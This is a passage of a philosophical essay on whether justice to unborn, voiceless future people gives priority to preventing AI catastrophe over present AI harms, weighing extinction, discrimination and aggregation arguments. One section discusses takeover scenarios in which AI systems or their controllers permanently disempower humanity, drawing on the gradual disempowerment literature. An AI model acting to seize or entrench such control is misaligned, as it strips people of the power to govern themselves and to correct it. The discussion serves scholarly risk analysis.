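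A defender of step 3 could build on this. If the agony a child would suffer counts against conceiving it, even though the child will then never exist, perhaps the happiness a child would enjoy counts in favour. But we can escape Hare's problem without accepting that, by judging each option by the complaints people would have if we chose it. The suffering child would have a terrible complaint if the couple conceived it, but nobody would have a complaint if they failed to conceive a happy one. By this test, everyone whom an AI extinction would kill has a complaint against it, and nobody else does.

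Philosophers call this difference between miserable and happy lives the procreation asymmetry. Johann Frick, another contractualist whom Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, uses it to support the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that adding an extra person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. He also borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome. When engineers make a road safer, the people they save later have descendants. The descendants' combined well-being is usually far greater than that of the people saved, but nobody counts it when deciding whether to build a crash barrier.

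Beard and Kaczmarek think that, when valuing a crash barrier, we may leave out the descendants of the people it saves because we have no idea what their lives will be like. That could be part of the explanation, but few people would think the barrier had become enormously more valuable if they learned that those descendants would be happy.

Many person-affecting views include something like neutrality. On the narrow version of these views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist, so extinction is bad because people die and because of how they die. On Parfit's wide version, an outcome is also worse if it benefits people less than another would have, even if those who miss out never exist, so extinction can be enormously bad. It doesn't follow that extinction is unjust to anyone, because Parfit was comparing outcomes. Beard and Kaczmarek note that he never finished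 his discussion of whether an act can be wrong when it wrongs no one.

Frick himself thinks extinction would be wrong because humanity as a whole has value, apart from the value of each person's life to that person. On impersonal views like this, the loss is bad even though nobody is there to suffer it. Similarly, someone who burned the only copy of a great symphony would have done something bad even if they owned the paper and nobody alive wanted to hear it, though they would not have wronged the symphony. An impersonal view is probably the easiest way to explain why extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive. But on this view, the people who never got to live would have no claim to justice, and it would make no difference whether they could have voted.

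### Justice with nobody to owe it to

A defender of the disenfranchisement argument could stop looking for a claimant and say that justice also includes undirected duties. Barrett and Schmidt imagine a button that would immediately remove injustices in some faraway country. It seems you ought to press it, whether or not you owe anything to the people there. If we have a duty to promote justice, we presumably have stronger reasons to promote more of it. The philosophers Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer conclude that we should concentrate on poor countries, where the same effort usually removes more injustice. But most of the people our choices affect may live in the future, so perhaps we should concentrate on them instead. Barrett and Schmidt call this "justice longtermism".

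Some philosophers think that justice is the absence of injustice. If so, a duty to promote justice is a duty to reduce injustice, and a world without people has none. Killing all eight billion people alive would be a monstrous injustice, but it would happen only once. If we expect 100 trillion future people, extinction would prevent more injustice than it caused as long as more than one in 12,500 of them would otherwise suffer something as bad as being killed. At today's global murder rate of roughly six in 100,000 a year, about one person in 250 would be murdered over a lifetime. A duty to minimise injustice would therefore have the odd result that we should let an AI kill everyone.

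Barrett and Schmidt point out that this duty would be only one consideration among several, so it needn't settle what we ought to do. They expect many people to find even that hard to accept. The alternative, a duty to produce as much justice as possible, would give us a reason to have more people so that there could be more justice among them. But nobody thinks that India is more just than Iceland because it has more people.

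The undirected duty makes more sense if it is conditional, so that however many people there are, we should help give them just institutions. This fits well with the philosopher John Rawls's idea that we have a "natural duty" to support just institutions. A conditional duty gives us reasons to prevent a permanent dictatorship or an unfair lending system, but no reason for or against there being people in 2150. It also doesn't depend on people lacking a voice, since you should press the button even if the people in the faraway country have the vote.

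### Four ways AI could turn out

Who has a claim against us depends, then, on what happens. The table compares four outcomes.

| Outcome | Who exists to hold a claim | What the claim is | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone alive at the time, including people born between now and then; nobody afterwards | Not to be killed, or exposed to a serious risk of it | The developers who took the risk and the governments that let them |
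| Survival under permanent AI or authoritarian control | Everyone born under it | A real say over how they live, and basic rights | The rulers, if they are human; the people who set the system up or allowed it |
| Survival with today's discrimination entrenched | Members of the disadvantaged groups, until someone puts it right | Equal treatment, and correction of past unfairness | First the people running the systems at the time; also those who built them |
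| Survival with good institutions | Everyone born | That earlier generations keep the institutions working and pass them on | Each generation, to the ones after it |

People living under permanent control are the clearest example of future people we could wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic means of regaining it. A finance ministry that lets an AI system write the budget has not disempowered anyone as long as parliament can reject the budget and switch the system off.

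This could happen through a coup, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could happen without anyone seizing power. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without them. Pay for human labour makes up around 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending around 70%, so companies need people as workers and as customers.

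If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose out to companies that don't. People who lose their wages lose much of their power as customers, unless governments redistribute income. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to stop the process.

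Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment from a milder, relative form. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Future people would have an obvious complaint, because they would fall below any reasonable minimum. In relative disempowerment, people might live as well as we do, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less influence over what happens. If we owed future people only a decent standard of living, they would have no complaint in this case.

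They could still complain that we gave away their power to govern themselves. Of all the complaints in the table, this one fits the word "disenfranchised" best. The person born in 2150 has no vote now because she doesn't exist yet, which is nobody's fault. But if she grows up and no vote of hers could change anything, her position is much more like that of the Swiss woman before 1971, because other people put her in it. If an AI system is in charge and can't have obligations, the people who built it or let it take over may be the only ones she can blame.

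*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that values fixed in a governing system can remain in force after the moral understanding of the people who live under it has changed. A system built in 1850 to enforce the values of its day might still keep women from voting.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises gradual scenarios for showing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, whereas in real history people reinterpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes reverse it. He quotes the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

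Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say people might fail to coordinate because pressure in one area, such as the economy, spreads to others, such as politics. Their best reply is that governments and economies have always depended on people, which has limited how badly they could treat them, and that AI might end this dependence. Past successes at resisting technology may therefore be a poor guide. But people will keep their bargaining power until AI has replaced most of them, which gives them time to object. Neither side has much evidence, since nothing like this has happened before. If Jedlička is right, the people of 2150 are more likely to have a bad period to recover from than a permanent loss, and their claim against us is smaller.

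Some of the tools of permanent control are already in use. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI can raise existential risk without further breakthroughs. The changes in power that concern them include the spread of AI surveillance. People who object to facial recognition on their street today may also be protecting people who are not yet born.

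Entrenched discrimination works differently, because an unfair decision can produce the data that justifies the next one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives loans as an example. If a lender wrongly turns down people from one group, they get fewer chances to build a business or a credit record, and the next round of decisions goes against them too. In one *FairSense* (2025) simulation of such a lending system, this feedback widens the gap between two groups until the system no longer meets its requirement to approve both at similar rates. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), fairness corrections that work at first often become less effective after several rounds, apparently because their designers assumed that the system would stay the same.

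Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, show that gaps between groups can become permanent even when every decision is fair. In their model, two groups of equal size compete for a limited number of places, for example at a college. Suppose each group has 100 members, 60 in group A and 40 in group B are well qualified, and there are 50 places. The selection rule gives 30 places to A and 20 to B, so half of the qualified people in each group get in. Going to college makes people more likely to be qualified, and the next generation starts from the resulting levels of qualification.

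If the model treats the groups identically, gaps open by chance and close again, though this can take a long time when college matters a lot. But if the group that happens to be ahead gets even a slight extra advantage, such as better contacts, the gap becomes permanent, even though the groups started out identical. The model is simple, and its authors tested it with further simulations rather than data on real colleges. They expect the real world to be worse, since real groups rarely start out equal.

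These future people have two separate claims, one against people alive today and one against their own contemporaries. Suppose a lender's AI system refuses a woman a mortgage in 2026, and a later version of the system refuses her granddaughter in 2080. The non-identity problem complicates the granddaughter's claim against the people of 2026, because if her grandmother had got the mortgage, the family would have moved and the granddaughter would probably never have been born. So she has to argue that they owed a fair system to whoever applied in 2080. The problem doesn't affect her claim against the lender of 2080, which is discriminating against someone who already exists.

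The lender bears more of the blame if the damage is easy to repair. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, cite research in which enforcing equality in each round widens long-run gaps. In their own model, however, simple investment policies can eliminate long-run gaps at little cost to the decision-maker. If that is true of real lenders, discrimination in 2080 will mostly be the fault of people who could have stopped it. We would still be responsible for starting it, and more so if we had made it hard to undo.

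Good institutions leave future people with the fewest complaints. They may still have grievances over debt or a damaged climate, but they will be able to change what they inherit. Whether people alive today have a complaint depends on what it took to establish those institutions.

### Which risks the argument covers

Under the disenfranchisement argument, permanent control, entrenched discrimination, and AI catastrophes that leave survivors in a ruined world are injustices to future people. Extinction is an injustice only to the people it would kill, some of whom are not yet born. Anyone who also wants to count the loss of everyone who would have come later has to accept that merely possible people have claims, probably weak ones, or appeal instead to beneficence or the value of humanity.

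This changes which AI risk should come first. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2060, and a 1% chance that it helps a dictatorship take over the world that year and rule for a thousand years. Extinction would wrong the roughly ten billion people alive at the time, while the dictatorship would wrong well over a hundred billion at today's birth rate. The number of people wronged isn't the only consideration, because killing someone is a worse wrong than ruling them without their consent, and many people would rather live under a dictator than not live at all. But someone who cares about AI for the sake of future people has at least as much reason to worry about permanent dictatorship as about extinction. They should also be wary of preventing extinction by giving one government or company permanent control over powerful AI.

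## Do theories of justice put future people ahead of the worst-off today?

Suppose everyone who might live after us has a claim against extinction caused by AI, even those who would never exist if it happened. Step 1 of the disenfranchisement argument still requires that those claims take priority over the claims of people AI is harming now, partly because future people have no say.

In an invented example, a government can spend a sum of money in one of two ways. Option A is certain to repair a faulty AI system that would otherwise refuse treatment to 10,000 patients, all of whom would die without it. Option B pays for safety research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. The harm that option A prevents is much graver than most of what AI does to people today. A refused loan, for example, can ruin someone's plans but rarely kills them.

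About 8.3 billion people are alive now, so B would save 830 of them on average if governments could take the same gamble many times. A saves about twelve times as many. But in *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put the number of future people at 100 trillion on the most cautious of their three estimates. Counting those people raises B's average to about ten million lives, a thousand times as many as A saves.

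But B does very little for any one person. It lowers her risk of dying in an extinction by one in ten million, roughly an American's risk of being killed on a twenty-mile drive. If she has forty years left to live, B is worth about two extra minutes of life to her.

### How many people there might be

Greaves and MacAskill get 10<sup>14</sup> by assuming that humanity lasts about a million years on Earth, as a mammal species might, with ten billion lives in each century. They think the expected number is far higher, because there could be 10<sup>27</sup> people if humanity settled the solar system and 10<sup>45</sup> digital minds if they spread across the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether either will happen, but in an average over possible futures, a tiny probability of an enormous population can count for more than a high probability of a modest one. On their figures, someone who is 99.99%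 sure that humanity will never fill the galaxy should still expect at least 10<sup>32</sup> future people. Their main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup>, and they offer 10<sup>14</sup> to readers who don't want the conclusion to depend on such speculative scenarios.

So the figure of 10<sup>14</sup> rests on cautious assumptions about where people might live and what they might become, but not about how long humanity will last. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) cites an argument by David Thorstad that reducing existential risk has a far lower expected value than longtermists might claim. For example, if humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction in every century, it would last about ten more centuries on average, and only about 100 billion more people would be born. B would then save about 10,800 lives, hardly more than A. People who think AI is very dangerous have particular reason to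 worry about this, unless they also expect the danger to pass once developers learn to control it.

| Assumption | Future people | Lives B saves in expectation | Lives saved by B for each one saved by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only people alive now | Not counted | 830 | 0.08 |
| Ten more centuries | 10<sup>11</sup> | About 10,800 | About 1 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate | 10<sup>14</sup> | About 10 million | 1,000 |
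| Their low estimate | 10<sup>18</sup> | 100 billion | 10 million |
| Their main estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10 trillion |

The effect of B is also a guess. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they estimate that a billion well-spent dollars would remove at least 1% of that risk. At that rate, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million costs $10 million. The same money would save around 2,500 lives if spent on mosquito nets, at about $4,000 per life. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures.

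On their most cautious estimate of future population, bed nets save more lives per dollar than further asteroid detection and slightly more than pandemic preparation. AI safety spending still saves far more, at 100 lives for every $100. So for anyone who distrusts the larger population estimates, the case for putting the far future first rests mainly on AI safety, which has the least evidence behind it of these interventions.

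Someone who accepts any of the three estimates and wants to save as many lives as possible in expectation should choose B. But that is the argument from numbers, which does not rely on step 1. A defender of the disenfranchisement argument needs a theory of justice that favours B for some reason other than the expected number of lives saved.

### One complaint at a time

Many philosophers think it can be unjust to add up different people's claims. Curran imagines a bystander who can stop a driverless train before it hits an unconscious man, though this will make all the passengers somewhat late. Most of us think she must stop it however many passengers there are. But if small losses add up, enough late passengers would justify letting him die. People who reject this kind of aggregation point out that nobody suffers the sum of all the delays. They also think that weighing minutes against a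 man's life shows him too little respect.

Contractualists compare complaints one pair at a time and try to satisfy whoever has the strongest. Each of the 10,000 patients can complain that she will certainly die without option A. Option B improves any one person's chances by at most one in ten million. So A wins, and would still win if there were 10<sup>45</sup> future people, because no individual among them would have a stronger complaint.

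Philosophers can compare people ex ante, by their prospects before anyone knows what will happen, or ex post, by how they would in fact fare, whoever they turn out to be. Curran's *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022) illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard is ill and needs all five to survive. Five other people are healthy, but one of them will catch the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest complaint, because he faces certain death and each of the others faces only a one-in-five risk. Ex post, somebody dies either way, so whoever would have caught the disease has as strong a complaint as Bernard.

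The ex post view looks better for option B, because B matters a great deal to anyone who would otherwise die. Curran argues that this view does not help B when the danger is a catastrophe. If 8.3 billion people each ran a separate one-in-ten-million risk, about 830 of them would almost certainly die, and the government could justify B by pointing to them. But extinction would kill either everyone or no one. Billions of people, or trillions if we include those yet to be born, have a complaint of death in favour of B, but each complaint must be discounted by 99.99999%, the chance that B makes no difference. If the government chose B, it could not tell the patients that it was letting them die to save people it expected to die without B.

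Some philosophers allow limited aggregation. They would save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, because quadriplegia, unlike a headache, is bad enough to compete with death. To test whether a tiny risk of death can compete with a likely death, Curran asks what someone would be required to accept to save another person. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. Most of us think he must cross, so his small risk does not compete with the child's likely death. Each person in option B probably has a much smaller chance at stake than Harry does, so by this test none of the trillions of complaints in its favour count against the patients.

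A defender of B could first ask whether the harms are comparable, and only then discount them for probability. Death is comparable to death, so all the complaints in favour of B would count, and there are enough of them to win even after discounting. Curran replies that this procedure would make ordinary life impossible. Suppose a new flight path saves a great many people time, but carries a minute chance that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of an island. Convenience is not comparable to death, so the procedure would rule out any flight over him. That seems a good reason to discount for probability before comparing the harms.

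A harder objection is that the argument rules out too much. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano above a city of ten million, with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone. A government can either make the city safe or pay for treatment that will save one man, Donald. Making the city safe would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people think the government should do it. But this case has the same structure as option B, so contractualists seem committed to saving Donald. Curran agrees that this would be hard to accept.

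She suggests that a government could justify a whole programme of disaster protection rather than each project in it. If it protects enough cities against enough dangers, it can expect to save somebody eventually. She also argues that disaster protection and projects to help the far future have low probabilities of success for different reasons. Evacuation plans work if the volcano erupts, so they are more likely to save lives over a longer period. Projects to help the far future are unlikely to succeed because we cannot control what happens so far ahead, and waiting longer does not change that. She therefore doubts that anyone could combine enough of them to make success likely.

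AI safety doesn't fit either description very well. The danger may come within decades, so preventing it doesn't require influencing events in the year 10,000, but nobody can be as sure that a given research project will work as engineers can be about an evacuation plan. Suppose governments together could cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%. Each living person's risk of death would fall by one percentage point. If governments failed to act, each person's complaint would be weaker than that of a patient facing certain death, but much stronger than that of someone refused a loan. So Curran's argument works better against a single grant than against a whole policy, and better when the present harm is severe. However, the stronger complaint belongs to the people who would be killed, not to the trillions who might have lived after them.

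Curran accepts that some readers will take this as evidence against contractualism rather than against longtermism. She still thinks that a plausible moral theory should require the bystander to save the man on the track and should at least permit work on catastrophic risks. She suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

Contractualists do give future people a kind of voice, since a principle is acceptable only if later people could not reasonably reject it either. But everyone gets the same voice, so making up for future people's lack of a vote doesn't give them priority over the worst-off today. If someone born in 2150 could sit with the patients while the government decides, her case would have to depend on what she stands to lose, which is a one-in-ten-million chance of existing.

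### Priority, sufficiency and savings

Critics of extinction-first policies are mostly concerned with the badly off, so a theory that favours the badly off is perhaps a fairer test. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Greaves and MacAskill say that the ex post version of this view supports their case much as aversion to risk does, because the projects they have in mind reduce the chance of catastrophe. Saving a twenty-year-old from a catastrophe gets extra weight, because if she died she would have had far less of a life than most people. The extra weight applies only to people the catastrophe would kill, since people who never exist are not badly off.

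If humanity survives, future people may well be richer than we are. Even 1.5% annual growth would make people more than four times richer in a century. Mogensen notes in *Staking Our Future* that the share of people in extreme poverty almost halved between 1990 and 2010 and could fall to zero within our lifetimes, though progress has slowed since he wrote. If extreme poverty disappears, today's poorest people are worse off than almost anyone who will live later, so prioritarians should put them first when the benefits are otherwise equal.

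However, priority is not enough to make A the better option if we also add up benefits across people. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, B saves a thousand lives for each one that A saves, so the patients' lives would have to count more than a thousand times as much as those of possible future people. Hardly any prioritarian gives that much extra weight to people who are a few times poorer. Anyone who wants priority for the badly off to justify choosing A must make that priority absolute or refuse to add up claims.

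The prediction that future people will be richer may also be wrong, and AI is one of the main reasons to doubt it. People who lost their wages, political influence and most of their resources to AI systems could be much worse off than anyone with a decent job today. Curran notes that if we expect future people to be badly off, their complaints may deserve more weight, which could weaken her argument against long-term projects. This reasoning would support work to prevent permanent AI rule more than work to prevent extinction.

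Sufficientarians care whether people have enough, and care much less whether some have more than others. The patients in option A fall below any decent minimum if they die untreated. Extinction would also push the people it killed below the minimum, but nobody else. So a sufficientarian has a reason to choose B for the sake of the people who would die, but that reason is not enough on the numbers in the example. She has a much stronger reason to prevent a future in which people live in poverty or without basic rights. If she expects later people to have plenty, she has no reason of justice to make them richer while others go without today.

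John Rawls comes closer to step 1. In *A Theory of Justice* he imagines people choosing principles without knowing which generation they belong to. He thinks they would want each generation to save enough for the next one to establish and keep up just institutions. This principle of just savings limits what a generation may spend on its own worst-off members. A government could not sell off the courts and schools to pay for larger benefits now, even if the poorest people alive would gain. On this view, future people have at least one claim on us that comes before some claims of today's poor.

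Rawls thinks that once just institutions are secure, a generation need not go on saving to make its successors richer. Nor does he treat later people's lack of a say as a reason to give them priority. He considers the complaint that later people profit from the work of earlier generations without making the same sacrifices. He answers that time runs in only one direction, and that because nobody can change this, it is not unjust. The same answer applies to unborn people's lack of a vote.

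The just savings principle does not clearly favour B either. A health service that lets a machine wrongly refuse treatment is a failing institution. Repairing it saves 10,000 people now and leaves the next generation a better health service. The principle concerns what people pass on to their successors, such as working courts, and does not obviously require them to have children.

### Weaker rights for people who are only expected

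These theories rank claims mainly by how much people stand to lose or how badly off they are. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that it also matters whether the person exists yet. He thinks distant future people already have rights against us, but weaker ones than people alive now have.

Floris's main example is about climate change. People today can protect those who will live in two thousand years from its worst effects, or spend the same resources on trivial benefits for themselves. They choose the trivial benefits. A hundred years later another generation solves the problem, so the distant people never suffer. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged the distant people by ignoring their claims when it made the decision.

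If the wrong happens at the time of the decision, somebody must hold a right at that time. Some philosophers say that future people will have rights once they exist, and that we violate those rights only then. Floris objects that, on this view, whether we have wronged them depends on luck, such as whether the later generation solves the problem. He argues instead that future people have moral status now as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them to the dead. If you carry out your grandmother's wishes because they were hers, you treat her as someone with claims on you, although she no longer exists. He answers the non-identity problem in the same way as Kumar.

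To show that these rights are weaker, he compares the opportunity to provide education to a poor community with providing it. The opportunity is valuable only for the sake of the education, so he concludes that the education is more valuable. In the same way, we care about expected persons only because we care about persons. So a person has a higher status and stronger rights than someone who is only expected to exist. This difference holds only at a given time. Someone born in 2150 will have full status then, and stronger rights than people expected in 2300.

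The strength of a right also depends on how much is at stake, so a grave interest of future people can still outweigh a trivial interest of ours. That is why choosing the trivial benefits was wrong. But Floris changes the example so that the money would feed people alive today who have long been unable to meet their basic nutritional needs. If feeding them matters as much as protecting people in the distant future, he says, we should feed them. He thinks this leaves room for longtermism as one key moral priority, but not as the most important one.

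On Floris's view, we should reject an AI surveillance system that would make airport queues slightly shorter today but leave people in 2150 under a government they could never remove. But if a government must choose between freeing a million people from that kind of rule now and sparing a million people from it in 2150, it should help the people alive now. Step 1 gives extra weight to people whom nobody can consult, but most of them cannot be consulted because they do not exist yet, and Floris gives them less weight for that same reason.

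Floris's reason for ranking future people lower is open to doubt. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer retells MacAskill's example of a hiker who leaves a shard of glass on the path. He harms whoever steps on it, even if she is not yet born when he drops it. She will be a full person when it cuts her, whereas an opportunity to provide education becomes education only if somebody uses it. Floris can answer that rights have to guide us when we act, and that she is not yet a full person then. But it isn't obvious why the strength of her claim should depend on her status when the hiker acts rather than when she is cut.

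His view may appeal partly because we are usually less sure of helping distant people. Floris does not settle whether status rises with the probability of existing or is the same for everyone above some threshold. If it rises, people expected in the year 12,000 would have weaker rights than people expected next year.

He does not show that any of these rights cover extinction. He mentions AI misalignment and nuclear war among the things that could determine whether distant people exist, but his examples are about how well they live. The rights he suggests, such as rights to a sustainable environment and sufficient material resources, help only people who exist, and he defends no right to be born. He also distinguishes expected persons from "merely possible persons", who could have existed but never do. Everyone whose birth was prevented by extinction would be a merely possible person.

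Still, his account could help a defender of step 3 identify someone whom extinction would wrong. On his view, the people expected in 2150 have moral status when a company gambles with their existence, and whether it wrongs them does not depend on what happens afterwards. So the company could have wronged them even if they never exist, as long as it violated a right they had. The defender would therefore need to show that they had a right not to be prevented from existing.

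It would also be odd for status to rise with the probability of existing, because a company could then weaken future people's claims by making extinction more likely, and remove them entirely by making it certain. Floris could avoid this by measuring the probability before the company acts. Even then, his view would not favour option B, because each future person has a lower status than a patient and far less at stake, and he gives no rule for adding their claims together.

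### Whether very high stakes override everything else

Greaves and MacAskill offer an argument for people who think morality is about more than producing the most good. Such people usually accept that we may sometimes favour our own projects and families, and that there are things we must not do to others even for a good cause. Greaves and MacAskill's principle is that "one ought to choose a near-best option" when the stakes are very high, nothing seriously wrong is involved and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. If B saves ten million lives and A saves 10,000, and nobody has to violate anyone's rights or give up much for B, the government should choose B.

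The Effective Altruism Forum post *in defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this principle extremely modest and points out that many non-utilitarians go further, accepting that even serious prohibitions give way when enough is at stake. Barrett and Schmidt argue that the usual case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. One reason may be that a person can choose to spend her money on her children's education, but a finance minister can't use public money that way. But a government also has stronger duties to the people it governs than a private donor has to strangers.

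The post is a response to the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who denies that we have a general duty to make things go as well as possible. She thinks we have to help others often enough, but may choose whom to help and how. The post gives the example of someone who can press a button to send a robot lifeguard to a drowning man, and argues that refusing because you prefer to support music would be outrageous. If a second button supported the arts and you could press only one, perhaps you could choose the arts over saving one life, but you could not choose them over preventing a genocide.

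These cases seem to show that we always have some reason to help, and that we are no longer free to choose when the difference is large enough. The choice between A and B is harder because both options save lives, and the patients' claims matter much more than a taste for music. The post adds that a good person wants to do what is best even when it is not a duty. That may be true, but the disenfranchisement argument was supposed to show that we owe it to future people to put them first.

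In the comments under the post, a reader credits Mogensen with an objection that fits Curran's train. Benefits to different people may add up when we ask which outcome is better, but not in the same way when we ask what we have most reason to do. If so, the stakes could be enormous and our reason to act still fairly weak. The post's author replies that we would then sometimes have to do one thing while hoping that we fail and the other happens instead. That is strange, though someone who stopped the train might feel something like it if she thought about the passengers long enough.

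In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) argues that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone has implications that are hard to accept. He presents a series of impossibility results against critics who would reject it even if we had promising ways of helping vast numbers of future people. A critic can instead say that our present ways of helping are not promising enough, and Curran stresses that future people's complaints are weak partly because of the projects now available to us.

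Hupfer worries about applying the principle repeatedly. In her view, one decision to favour the far future may harm nobody, but many such decisions could move money away from the people most in need, especially in poor countries. She compares this to a law that does not mention a minority but gradually gives a better-off group nearby resources that the minority would have received. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and it is reasonable to say the law has seriously harmed them.

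In the worked example, if the government chose B over A every year for twenty years, 200,000 patients would die, and its choices would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of preventing an extinction. Hupfer thinks longtermists cannot easily forbid such a pattern. If serious harm to present people is always wrong, repeatedly putting the far future first is wrong and longtermism fails. If high enough stakes can justify the harm, they always will, because there could always be trillions of future lives at risk. She supports this with the per-$100 figures based on 10<sup>24</sup> future people. Her point is weaker on the most cautious estimate, where nets do better than asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness, but it still applies to AI.

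It also matters who runs the AI system that is refusing the treatment. If a disease is killing the patients and the government is deciding where to send aid, choosing B may violate nobody's rights. But if the government runs the system, it is wrongly denying people care it owes them, and it can't treat stopping as one charitable project among others. A company whose own system discriminates against borrowers is in a similar position. Greaves and MacAskill limit their principle to choices that involve no serious wrong of this kind, so even if the principle is correct, it does not permit people to keep causing harm with AI while they pay for safety research.

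The principle offers less protection to people who need aid. Greaves and MacAskill say their claim is about the world as it is now, in which AI safety gets very little money. They are not sure the far future would still come first if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best long-term projects. That would be more than ten trillion dollars a year, over fifty times what rich countries now give in foreign aid, so the worst-off might have to wait a long time to get priority.

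## When do present and future people want different things from AI policy?

If only people alive now count, the government in the earlier example should repair the AI system that refuses treatment. The repair saves 10,000 patients, far more than the safety research would save on average by cutting the chance of extinction by one in ten million. If the same money cut that chance by one in 100,000, the research would save 83,000 living people on average, and the government could choose it without counting future people. The two options break even at about one in 830,000, since that fraction of 8.3 billion people is 10,000.

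Above that point, anyone willing to add up lives already has a reason to prefer the research, and the disenfranchisement argument strengthens that reason. Below it, the case for the research depends on the claims of future people.

It isn't obvious whether present and future people would disagree about actual spending on AI safety. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a billion dollars of safety research saves 83,000 living people, at about $12,000 each, if the catastrophe would otherwise come soon enough to kill them. Mosquito nets save a life for $4,000. But if the chance of catastrophe this century is above about 0.3%, three times what Greaves and MacAskill assume, and a billion dollars still removes a hundredth of it, the research saves more living people per dollar than nets do. For anyone who believes a figure near 5%, the median in the survey that Bliss cites, the benefit to living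 people is enough to justify the research.

### What living people would pay

Governments usually ask what their own citizens would pay to be safer. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies call this amount the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to events that would kill at least five billion people.

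Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% in a decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

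Shulman and Thornley propose a programme of vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They discount this benefit by 7% a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so their share of the benefit is about $517 billion.

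The weakest figure is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a very large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defence would need more detail. Most of the money goes to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. At their prices, the benefits to living Americans would cover the cost of the AI part if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about one in 50,000. On Ord's estimate, that is roughly a five-hundredth of the decade's AI risk. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about that risk would have to believe that the research removes a much larger share of it to reach the same conclusion.

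Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches larger figures with a model that also gives no weight to future generations. In the baseline version, AI carries a one-off extinction risk of 1%, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. When he varies the assumptions, the average optimal share is above 8%, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

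These calculations show that the work is worth paying for, but not that it should come before work on present harms. At $7 million a life, repairing the AI system in the example is worth $70 billion, so a government using this test would probably fund the repair too. The $7 million also reflects what Americans can afford. A critic speaking for the poorest people alive will answer that $4,000 can save one of them.

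Shulman and Thornley compare their programme with a strong longtermist policy, which would raise taxes and cut programmes such as Social Security to fund more precautions, including refuges where survivors could restart civilisation. They argue that voters would reject such a policy and that it would achieve little more, because each precaution leaves less risk for the others to reduce. If safer laboratories and early detection would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, the first one adopted would cut the risk by half a percentage point and the second by only a quarter of a point. Refuges do little for people alive now, but Shulman and Thornley would let governments build them if citizens chose to pay. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

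So present and future people differ fairly little on how much to spend on safety. They differ more on another part of the strong policy, very cautious regulation of new technology. Shulman and Thornley note that such regulation could deprive people alive today of cures for diseases.

### Who the victims would be

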